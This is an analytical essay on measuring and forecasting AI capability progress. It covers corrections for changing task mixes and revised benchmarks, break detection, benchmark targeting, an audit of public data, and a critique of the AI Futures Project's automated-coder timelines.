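On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining begins. The delay is probably real, because the prospectus had already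 mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the objection also applies to forecasting, since a gap between two models could reflect slower research or a deliberate pause, and outsiders would struggle to tell which without Anthropic's internal dates.

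## Correcting for measures that change over time

METR could draw on years of Anthropic's records, but a long series helps a forecaster only if its early and late values are comparable. Between measurements, researchers may delegate different tasks to AI, evaluators may replace the test, progress may speed up or slow down, and laboratories may start training models to score well on the test. Statisticians have ways to correct for all of these problems, but each relies on an assumption that can fail.

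### When the mix of tasks changes

A shift in the mix of tasks can account for much of a rise in a pooled success rate. Suppose OpenAI's pool contained only monitoring training runs (79% success), launching them (35%) and writing inference code (25%). If these made up 20%, 40% and 40% of the pool, the overall success rate would be 40%. If the shares changed to 50%, 25% and 25%, it would be 55%, with no change in the success rate on any of the three. That 15-point rise is nearly two-thirds of the rise OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October.

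The usual repair is to choose fixed shares and apply them to every period:

adjusted rate at time *t* = Σ *w_k* × *p_k*(*t*)

Here *w_k* is the fixed share of tasks of kind *k*, and *p_k*(*t*) is the success rate on them at time *t*. The adjusted rate can change only if the success rate on some kind of task changes. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in countries with different age structures.

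The result depends on which shares the analyst fixes. In this table the October rates are OpenAI's, while the March rates (60%, 30% and 20%) and the shares are hypothetical.

| Shares | March | October | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month's own (20/40/40, then 50/25/25) | 32% | 55% | 23 points |
| March's in both months | 32% | 40% | 8 points |
| October's in both months | 43% | 55% | 12 points |

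Weighting by October's shares gives a larger rise because it puts more weight on monitoring, which improved most. Those shares suit a forecast of how useful agents will be in their current role. A forecast of when AI could do all of a laboratory's research should instead weight each kind of work by its share of that research, including work that people never delegate. OpenAI already uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of that output, so there would be almost no data for estimating a success rate on some of the most important work.

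Reweighting is also least precise when the mix of tasks has changed most. If inference code tasks keep a weight of 40% but researchers now delegate only 20 of them a month, the measured success rate on them has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This alone contributes about 4 points of error to the adjusted rate.

The method assumes that tasks of each kind stay equally hard. If researchers start giving agents harder inference coding tasks, the adjusted rate will understate the improvement. Narrower categories reduce this problem but leave fewer tasks in each.

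New kinds of task are harder to correct for, because they have no earlier success rate. Suppose 30% of October's tasks are of a kind that nobody delegated in March, and agents succeed at 40% of them. If agents have not become worse at this work, their success rate in March would have been between 0% and 40%. Weighted by their share of October's tasks, the new tasks therefore add between 0 and 12 percentage points to the measured improvement. Leaving them out would ignore work that agents have only recently become good enough to attempt.

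A laboratory could avoid most of these difficulties by saving a few hundred of March's tasks, with the code and data they require, and running each new agent on them. The mix and difficulty of the tasks would then stay the same. The saved tasks would in effect be a benchmark made from the laboratory's own work, and the laboratory would eventually have to replace them.

### When evaluators replace the test

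Some revisions are easy to handle because past values can be recalculated from stored results. METR could recalculate its horizons this way when it corrected its curve-fitting in March 2026, and Epoch AI could do the same for its capability index when it adopted a Bayesian method on November 4. The Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values for each model. Forecasters only have to avoid mixing old and new values in one series.

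New tasks are harder to deal with, because the old results do not show how a model would have done on them. Evaluators can link the two versions by running both on the same models and fitting a line:

new score = α + β × old score + error

If β is 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount, and growth rates stay the same. If β is 1.2, the same models appear to improve 20% faster on the new version.

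Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated this link for METR's move to its current suite of 228 tasks, using the seven models that had horizons on both suites. On a logarithmic scale, β was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Dividing METR's old doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to the 131 and 89 that METR found with the new suite. For the period since 2019, the same calculation gives 163 days, but METR's figure stayed at 196, so a link estimated from seven models may not hold for the whole record.

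Ignoring the link can make growth appear to accelerate. If horizons doubled twice a year on the old suite and three times a year on the new one, a forecaster who joined the two series without converting them would see growth speed up by a factor of 1.5. Converting the earlier growth to the new scale reduces that factor to 1.24, with a range of 1.08 to 1.47 due to uncertainty in β. Testing more models on the new suite alone would not narrow this range, because the same link converts all of the old scores.

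Links between tests also depend on the scale. Costa compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with its successor MMLU-Pro, using six models tested on both.

| Scale for the scores | β |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.98 |
| Normal distribution (probit) | 1.04 |
| Raw percentage | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

On the log-odds scale, progress looks about equally fast on the two tests, while on the logarithmic scale it looks twice as fast on MMLU-Pro. Log-odds and probit are the more natural choices for percentages. But the 95% interval for the log-odds slope is 0.79 to 1.16. Costa calculates that, with so few models, an analysis on either of these scales could reliably detect only a departure of about 25% from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 models, or fewer if they ranged more widely in ability.

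Linking assumes that both tests measure the same ability. The forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a case where this assumption fails. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. GPQA would therefore rank as the harder test if the two were linked through human scores, but as the easier one if they were linked through those models' scores. The ranking could also differ between two generations of AI models if a laboratory changed what it trained them to do.

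Graders need links too. OpenAI could join its September and November series of success rates by applying both methods to the same month's sessions.

### Anchor tasks and anchor models

Evaluators can also keep some tasks unchanged in every version of a test and measure the difficulty of new tasks against them. These anchor tasks work only if they stay equally hard for models of the same ability, and they don't if they leak into training data. A model with a true success rate of 50% that has memorised the answers to a fifth of the anchors will score 60%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.08 for the coding benchmark WeirdML. On an anchor test with that slope, the extra 10 percentage points would raise the model's estimated ability by about 5 index points, or more than four months of progress at 14 points a year.

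Keeping the anchors secret makes leakage less likely. Evaluators can also check for leakage by periodically writing fresh tasks of similar difficulty. If newer models do much better on the anchors than on the fresh tasks, and older models do not, the anchors have probably leaked.

Anchors also saturate, some much faster than others. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If models gain 14 points a year, a test like WeirdML would stay informative for about two and a half years and a test like ARC-AGI for about 11 months. Tests like ARC-AGI are better at separating similar models, since one index point changes the expected score by about 5 percentage points near the middle of the range, compared with about 2 for WeirdML. Using both kinds of test and replacing some anchors each year gives precision and a longer record.

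Models can also serve as anchors, because a model that has finished training cannot learn tasks that people write later. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. A laboratory can also rerun its own retired models, though outsiders may lose access to them. But old models fail almost everything on a test hard enough for new ones, so the panel needs recent models too.

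Epoch AI's index sets its scale by giving two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, fixed scores. Those scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to these two. An error in the estimated gap between the two models would stretch or shrink the whole scale, which would change the yearly gain in points but would not produce a false acceleration.

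Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The rule prevents weak links, but it could make the strongest models the last to appear in the trend, because a model that scored above 90% on almost every benchmark would have no index value until someone tested it on harder ones.

### When progress changes pace

An analyst who suspects in advance that progress sped up on a particular date can test for a break by fitting a line whose slope may change at that date, then dividing the estimated change in slope by its standard error. If the slope did not change, a ratio above about 2 or below about −2 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

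An analyst who tests many dates for a break and reports the strongest result is more likely to raise a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests of neighbouring dates use mostly the same data, so the real increase is smaller, but it is still large. In the textbook case of a change in average level, searching the middle 70% of a long series raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 35%. Bringing it back to 5% requires a test statistic of about 3 instead of 2. Picking a date by looking at a chart is also a search, which is a reason for caution about the October 2025 break in Anthropic's index.

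Standard thresholds for detecting a break in a trend assume long, regular series, but records of AI models are short and irregular. It is safer to simulate steady progress, as Ho and colleagues did, using the real series' release dates and noise. The analyst can then count how often a search of the simulated data finds a break as strong as the one in the real data.

Epoch AI chose between a single line and a line with a break by using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

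BIC = *n* × ln(sum of squared errors / *n*) + *k* × ln *n*

In this formula, *n* is the number of models and *k* is the number of fitted parameters. The trend with the lower BIC is preferred. A break adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope. With 30 models, a break has to reduce the sum of squared errors by about 20% to lower the BIC.

Even when a break is real, its date may be unclear. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the ECI rose by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon rose by 40% in October 2024. The rise of reasoning models could explain both, but then the estimated date of the same change differs by six months depending on the measure. There may also have been no single date. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method focuses on a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations may be more continuous.

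A model with a drifting slope allows for this:

level next month = level this month + slope this month

slope next month = slope this month + a small random change

Each observed score is the level plus measurement error. The analyst updates the estimates of level and slope with every new model, giving recent results more weight. If the level and slope do not change randomly, the fitted trend is a straight line. If the random changes are large, the estimated slope follows the latest scores closely, including their errors.

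This approach does not require a break date, but it assumes that the pace changes gradually. After a sudden break, the estimated slope will lie between the old and new rates for some time. The typical size of the random changes in the slope greatly affects long forecasts but is hard to estimate from a few dozen models. If these changes give the slope a standard deviation of 4 points a year after one year, they alone add an error of about 2 points to a one-year forecast of the level and about 12 points to a three-year forecast. A straight-line forecast does not account for this error.

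Many forecasters fit a line to recent data and must choose how far back to go. For evenly spaced models, the standard error of the slope is roughly √(12*s*² / (*n* × *W*³)), where *s* is the error in each score, *n* is the number of models a year and *W* is the window in years. If the pace rises by *a* points a year each year, the fitted slope understates the current pace by *a* × *W* / 2. The table assumes six models a year, an error of 2 points in each score, and a pace that rises by 4 points a year each year.

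| Window | Standard error (points a year) | Shortfall from old data (points a year) | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.0 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 18 months | 1.5 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 3 years | 0.5 | 6 | 6.0 |

The best window is about 15 months in this example. It would be longer if progress were steadier or scores were noisier, and a forecaster has to estimate both the steadiness and the noise from the same short record.

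More frequent releases can also make progress look faster, partly because analysts look only at the best scores. Epoch AI addressed this problem in one version of its analysis by interpolating between releases. With an error of 2 points in each score, the highest-scoring of three equally good models will, on average, look 1.7 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 12 will look 3.3 points better. A laboratory that went from three releases a year to 12 would appear to gain 1.6 points without improving its models.

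### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve it for its own sake. For example, a year of ordinary research might raise a laboratory's general capability and its benchmark score by 10 points each. Work aimed only at the benchmark might raise the score twice as fast without improving general capability. If the laboratory moved 30% of its effort to such work, capability would rise by 7 points and the score by 13. A forecaster relying on the score would conclude that progress had sped up by 30%, although growth in general capability had slowed by 30%.

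A team can target a benchmark without intending to cheat. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score. If the standard deviation is 1 point for the versions' true abilities and 2 points for the benchmark's error, the winner will score about 4 points above the average version, but its true ability will be less than 1 point higher.

A measure that relies on few tasks is especially easy to distort. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a laboratory could raise its result, perhaps inadvertently, by training on similar work. Solving two more of those tasks would raise the success rate in that range by 14 percentage points. One reader agreed that current measurements are noisy and easy to game, but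 argued that the six-year trend and similar results on other data still support exponential growth. This is a good defence of the long-run trend, but it gives less reason to trust a recent change in its slope.

Forecasters can check for targeting by comparing the score with a held-out measure, a test of similar abilities that nobody uses to train or choose models. If the two used to rise together and the targeted score then starts rising faster, its link to general capability has probably weakened. When each score has an error of 2 points, the gap between them has an error of 2.8 points, so a gap that widened by 5 points a year would take a little over a year to clearly exceed the error.

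Epoch AI compared four measures and found that progress sped up on all but WeirdML, which is also the closest of the four to a held-out measure. The other three focus on programming and mathematics, where laboratories have explicitly tried to improve their models, so part of the acceleration may reflect familiarity with the tests. Models may also have improved greatly at programming in general but less under WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools. A forecaster could separate these explanations with a new programming test that combined unfamiliar problems with ordinary working conditions.

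Held-out measures lose their value if staff consult them too often. Once a team uses the results to choose between training runs, it is optimizing for the measure. To limit this, a laboratory could have people outside the training teams run the test every three months and withhold the scores for individual tasks.

TechRadar reports that OpenAI's capability index combines public benchmarks with tests the company developed itself. Publishing separate growth rates for the two groups would be a useful check, provided OpenAI also disclosed which tests its researchers use to guide training. The index has grown slightly faster than Epoch AI's, but this is not evidence that OpenAI targeted the tests in its index, because the two indexes use different benchmarks and cover different periods.

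Targets can also push a measure down. If a higher rate of progress triggers expensive safeguards, a laboratory has a reason to choose the baseline or test that gives the lower figure. An outside evaluator can guard against pressure in either direction by committing to a method before seeing the results.

### An audit of the public record

Costa's paper began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data. The data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, so the paper became an audit of the data. It covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions, 27 sources and 144 dated events up to August 12, 2026. The events include corrections and findings of contamination as well as model releases and test results.

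The largest gap is in training compute. Costa found compute estimates for 43 systems and METR time horizons for 26. Only seven systems had both, none of them from 2026, so a forecaster could use only those seven to predict time horizons from training compute. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed model in the sample from 2026.

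Companies decide which training compute figures to disclose, so the missing figures are not random. The relationship among the seven older models may not hold for the newest ones, whose developers keep their compute secret. Laboratories know their own training compute, so they can study this relationship with far more data. Costa acknowledges that private records may be much denser, but they do not help independent forecasters unless companies release them.

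The measurements also come mostly from one source. METR produced 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results. Although the data include 16 sources, Costa calculates that they are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally represented sources. Results from one programme can share errors in the tasks, human completion times and scoring. If the correlation between these errors is 0.3, 52 results estimate the average level about as precisely as three independent results would. An error that affected every model equally would not distort the growth rate, but one that grew with task length would.

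The 73% share probably overstates METR's dominance. METR's 52 results appear to be two horizons for each of 26 models, one at each of two success rates, and both horizons come from the same curve. Counting each model once would reduce the share to 58%. The audit also includes only 62 benchmark results, compared with the 1,324 scores that Ho and colleagues used. Costa says the percentages describe only the systems in the sample.

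The audit is a recent preprint by one author and deserves moderate weight. Costa published the data and analysis scripts, so others can check the counts. The findings about missing compute data and revised tests do not require complicated statistics. The estimated links are weaker evidence, because they use six or seven AI models and treat the old scores as exact. Costa did not compare existing forecasts with outcomes, so the audit does not show how wrong those forecasts are. The most useful result for a forecaster who joins METR's old and new horizons is the interval for β, which is so wide that an apparent 1.5-fold acceleration could be almost no acceleration.

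## Turning signals into a probability forecast

After correcting a series for changed tasks or leaked test questions, a forecaster has a level and a growth rate. To estimate how likely a laboratory is to reach a milestone by some date, the forecaster also needs to know how far off the projection could be. One short formula is enough to calculate this probability when the milestone is a score on a capability index, but a milestone such as the full automation of coding requires a chain of assumptions, several of which nobody can yet test.

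### A worked forecast

All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. A laboratory's index stands at 160, and its estimated growth rate is 15 points a year, with a standard error of 3 points a year. The true rate also drifts, and its change over a year has a standard deviation of 4 points a year. Each index score has a measurement error of 2 points.

The central forecast after *h* years is 160 + 15*h*. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

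variance = 9*h*² + 16*h*³/3 + 8

The first term is the square of the error from the slope, since an error of 3 points a year becomes 3*h* points after *h* years. The second term, for drift, grows with the cube of time because the slope moves further from its starting value each year, and an early change affects the index in every later month. The 8 is the sum of two measurement error variances of 4 each, one for today's score and one for the future score.

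The 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the central forecast.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% range | Range from slope error alone | Share of variance: slope / drift / measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | ±8 | ±5 | 40% / 24% / 36% |
| 2 | 190 | ±15 | ±10 | 42% / 49% / 9% |
| 3 | 205 | ±25 | ±15 | 35% / 62% / 3% |

Better tests would noticeably improve the one-year forecast but would hardly help the three-year one, because most of its error comes from possible changes in the pace of progress.

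The extra width matters most for unlikely outcomes. The chance that the index is at 205 or above after two years is about 5% with all three errors, but only 0.6% with slope error alone. A laboratory that counted only slope error would underestimate the risk of such a jump almost ninefold.

A forecaster can also use the calculation to estimate when the index will reach 190. The median is two years, with a 10% chance of reaching it within about 17 months and a 90% chance within about 44 months. The range extends about 20 months past the median but only about seven months before it, because unexpectedly slow growth delays the date by more than equally unexpected fast growth brings it forward.

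Drift is the hardest of these numbers to choose. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The growth rate therefore rose by 14% and then by 37%. For an index that gains 15 points a year, equivalent changes would be about 2 and 5.5 points a year, so a standard deviation of 4 is plausible. Some of the apparent change was probably noise, which would make the true drift smaller.

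The errors in the starting point and the fitted slope are also probably correlated, because if today's score is too high by chance, it raises both. With a correlation of 0.5, the one-year range would widen from ±7.8 to ±8.8.

### Signals that share errors

A forecaster might try to reduce the slope error by averaging several signals, such as a public index, an internal index and a time horizon. How much this helps depends on how far their errors move together. For *n* equally noisy signals with a correlation of ρ between each pair's errors:

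effective number of independent signals = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Five signals with a correlation of 0.7 carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones (5 / 3.8). If each gave the growth rate with a standard error of 3, their average would have a standard error of 2.6. A forecaster who treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.3 and report a two-year range of ±12.5 points instead of ±14.5.

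Adding more signals of the same kind would not help much. With a correlation of 0.7, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.4 independent signals. Adding one equally noisy signal whose errors are unrelated to the others would raise the total from 1.3 to 2.3. For a laboratory that already has five automatically graded benchmarks, a small randomised trial could therefore add more information than a sixth benchmark.

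The correlation is usually a guess, because measuring it would require many cases in which someone later learned the true value. But five signals are worth fewer than two independent ones at any correlation from 0.5 to 0.9. They are worth 1.7 at 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.9.

When signals differ in quality, the more precise ones should get more weight. For two signals with standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best weight on the first is:

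*w*₁ = (*s*₂² − ρ*s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂)

If the standard errors are 2 and 4, the first signal gets 80% of the weight when the errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.7, it gets 118% and the second gets −18%. The negative weight is mathematically correct because the noisier signal then mainly indicates the direction of the shared error. Relying on a negative weight is unwise when the correlation is a guess, so a forecaster would usually drop the second signal.

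### What reported intervals leave out

Most published intervals cover sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from which models and tasks happened to be in the data. They usually don't account for the chance that the forecaster chose the wrong curve, that the metric is a poor guide to the target, or that AI will speed up AI research.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart of Anthropic's index and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, the index would gain 49 points over the next two years with a ratio of 1.63 and 57 with METR's ratio of 1.9.

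A forecaster who cannot choose between two curves can give each a probability and mix the forecasts. With equal weights, mixing adds the square of half the gap between the two forecasts to the variance. The added variance is 16 for dprkay's and METR's slopes. For a straight line and a hyperbola that gain 28 and 56 points in two years, it is 196, more than twice the total variance of the two-year forecast above.

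In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how she made this choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent trend might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. METR estimated at the time that the horizon had doubled every 109 days for models since 2024, and that rate would have given about 60 hours. Her range therefore gave the faster trend fairly little weight, a judgement she could not have derived from a confidence interval.

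**The link to the target.** Ho and colleagues converted their index into time horizons with the formula

horizon = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

where *C* is capability in their original units. They projected a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their interval for the slope, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, becomes a spread of 0.66 units after three years. Since e^(3.69 × 0.66) is 11.4, almost exactly the ratio of 30 to 2.6, the interval for the horizon seems to contain slope error alone. It makes no allowance for models that lie off the conversion line, or for work that differs from METR's tasks.

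That last difference can be large. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of only 4. That fivefold error equals ten months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

Redwood Research estimates that the time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and sees no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. Naam found a factor of 33 for OpenAI's real work. His figure is for 80% success, so the two are not directly comparable, but using a factor of 33 instead of 3 would shift a forecast by 15 months.

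If better models speed up AI research, capability grows faster as it rises. Suppose a capability index has been rising 15 points a year, and each 15-point gain from now on makes further research 20% faster. The index then rises by 17 points in one year, 37 in two and 65 in three, instead of 15, 30 and 45. A symmetrical range around the old trend does not account for this feedback, which only pushes the index above the trend.

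Forecasters can easily count the feedback twice, because recent growth already includes some help from AI. The AI Futures Project found this mistake in its own forecasting model, which had treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would have achieved alone. This made the model's predicted dates too early.

The worked forecast can now include these errors. Suppose the target is for agents to do day-long research tasks without supervision. The forecaster estimates that this requires the measured index to rise by 30 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The forecaster also sees a 50% chance that feedback is as strong as just described.

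| What the forecast includes | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope error only | Under 0.1% | 50% | 95% |
| Plus drift and measurement error | 0.1% | 50% | 84% |
| Plus an uncertain requirement | 9% | 50% | 79% |
| Plus a 50% chance of feedback | 10% | 60% | 88% |

Uncertainty about the required rise matters most for the first-year forecast. The index is very unlikely to rise by 30 points in the first year, but the agents might need only 15. A forecaster who included only the uncertainty in the trend would have dismissed an event with a one-in-ten chance.

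### The AI Futures model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, presents the most detailed public model of this kind. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can take over all of a leading AI company's coding. In practice, this means the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

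The model simulates the growth of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. Growth slows if the supply of chips or staff slows, and it speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Each simulation draws different values for the uncertain parameters, and the spread of results across simulations is the forecast.

A simulation also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Nobody has built one, so the forecasters extend an observable trend until it reaches the value they think an automated coder would have. The original model used METR's time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more such trends in August.

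| Anchor | Observed trend | What the forecasters must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's measurements | The horizon of an automated coder, and whether growth is faster than exponential |
| Coding uplift | Staff surveys, trials and private estimates | Uplift today, its doubling time, and uplift at full automation |
| Revenue | Annualised revenue of the leading AI developer | The revenue that a company would have on reaching the milestone |

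The horizon requirement is extremely uncertain. In an earlier model, described in *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) had to guess it for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than an automated coder. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, with a median of ten years, and Jurkovic's ran from 16 to 4,000 working hours. By August 2026, the forecasters doubted that any finite horizon would necessarily correspond to an automated coder.

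#### The uplift calculation

In the simplest version of the uplift method, the quantity uplift − 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 isolates AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The time to an automated coder is:

time = doubling time × log₂((uplift at full automation − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at full automation, and a doubling time of five months for AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1. That contribution must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

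| Assumption | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at full automation | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.5 today | 5.2 | October 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | 8.9 | April 2030 |

The full model's median is 32, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, which comes from METR's follow-up trial. Raising the endpoint from 20 to 32 delays the result by only four months, whereas varying today's uplift across its plausible values shifts it by up to two years.

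The doubling time depends on Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift − 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt that growth was slower.

This is weak evidence for a growth rate. The first survey's figure is a median among people chosen from the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second survey's is a geometric mean. Subtracting 1 also magnifies errors in the lower figure. The uncorrected doubling time would be 1.4 months if the first uplift had been 1.1, and 2.7 months if it had been 1.5.

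The forecasters acknowledge that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but assume this bias has not grown much. If the first group actually worked more slowly with AI, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, then uplift − 1 started below zero, so it had no doubling time.

In the full model, AI coding agents and human programmers both supply coding labour. Three quantities determine how automation unfolds: today's uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability level at which AI can do all of them. In the uplift version, the forecasters enter the current growth rate of uplift, and the model calculates that capability level. In the other two versions, the trend in time horizon or revenue determines it.

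#### Revenue and the choice of weights

For the revenue anchor, the forecasters fitted an exponential curve relating the leading company's revenue to the ECI. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 index points. If, hypothetically, a company with an automated coder had 20 times today's revenue, the curve would put that milestone about 20 index points away, or 16 months at 15 points a year. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year, but the forecasters expect this to slow soon and use a current rate of five to seven times a year. At sixfold growth, the milestone would be 20 months away.

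Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model mixes the resulting distributions. Uplift gets the most weight because its value at full automation is less uncertain than the required time horizon or revenue, and because its growth with effective compute should be closer to exponential than the time horizon's. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure.

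This choice replaces a well-measured trend whose endpoint is unclear with uplift, which has a clearer endpoint but is poorly measured. In December 2025 Kokotajlo called uplift a much better trend to extrapolate, if only good data existed, and imagined a high-quality study every six months. No such series existed yet in August. The reasons for favouring uplift are good, but they would justify giving it a large weight only if someone measured it well.

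The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the methods were independent, because all three use the same projections of effective compute and each forecaster guessed the parameters for every method. With a correlation of 0.7, three methods provide only as much evidence as 1.25 independent ones. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values.

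Each forecaster then adjusted the model's output by judgement. The August forecasts for an automated coder were:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo worked with the same model and evidence, yet their medians differ by 26 months and their 90th percentiles by 40 years. Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier.

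### Objections to the model

Much of the forecast is judgement. METR's horizons, the ECI, company revenues and the survey answers are data, although the surveys are weak. Today's true uplift, all the values for a hypothetical automated coder, the weights and the final adjustments are guesses. The December 2025 post acknowledged that only some of the parameters had an empirical basis. The team behind it replied that forecasters who reject models also guess, but keep their guesses in their heads, and that readers can enter their own values on the project's website.

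That is a good reason to build the model, but it does not show that the model's probabilities are calibrated. Mistakes in the structure of the model have mattered more than new evidence. In their April 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate uplift − 1 between the present and a superhuman coder, but their code interpolated uplift itself. For a rise from 1.1 to 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. This mistake alone made one of their median forecasts about nine months too early.

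The December 2025 rebuild moved Lifland's median-parameter date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of these five years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before full automation, partly because the old model had ignored how software improvements get harder to find. The rest came in roughly equal parts from new parameter estimates, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and including computing power for experiments. A confidence interval from the old model would not have reflected any of these errors. By April 2026, newer evidence had moved the dates back toward the present, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

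The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A deliberate pause would delay the milestone without showing that the model was wrong. This assumption is meant to be more informative than a guess about how much governments or companies will slow down. But a company planning its security work needs to know when the system will exist, so it has to add its own probability of a delay.

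The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should narrow the forecast on average, but that the range could widen if progress looked slower, because the remaining probability would spread over more years. Waiting therefore may not give a laboratory a precise date.

### The November revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues replaced their August figures within three months because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they inferred from METR's estimates that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

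The forecasters now focused on a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them thought such a system was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear growth in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
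| Uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data about Anthropic, so an unusual year there would affect several of them at once. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that METR's report was "missing too much" because of the redactions.

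The first method is also too strict because it discards every simulation that does not match a speed-up of 1.7, although METR's range for total acceleration was 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI could be from 1.2 to 2.1. Suppose the model had given a 4% chance to a true speed-up of 1.7 and a 96% chance to one of 1.2, and METR's result was ten times as likely if the true speed-up is 1.7. The probability of 1.7 should then rise to 29%, but the first method would raise it to 100%.

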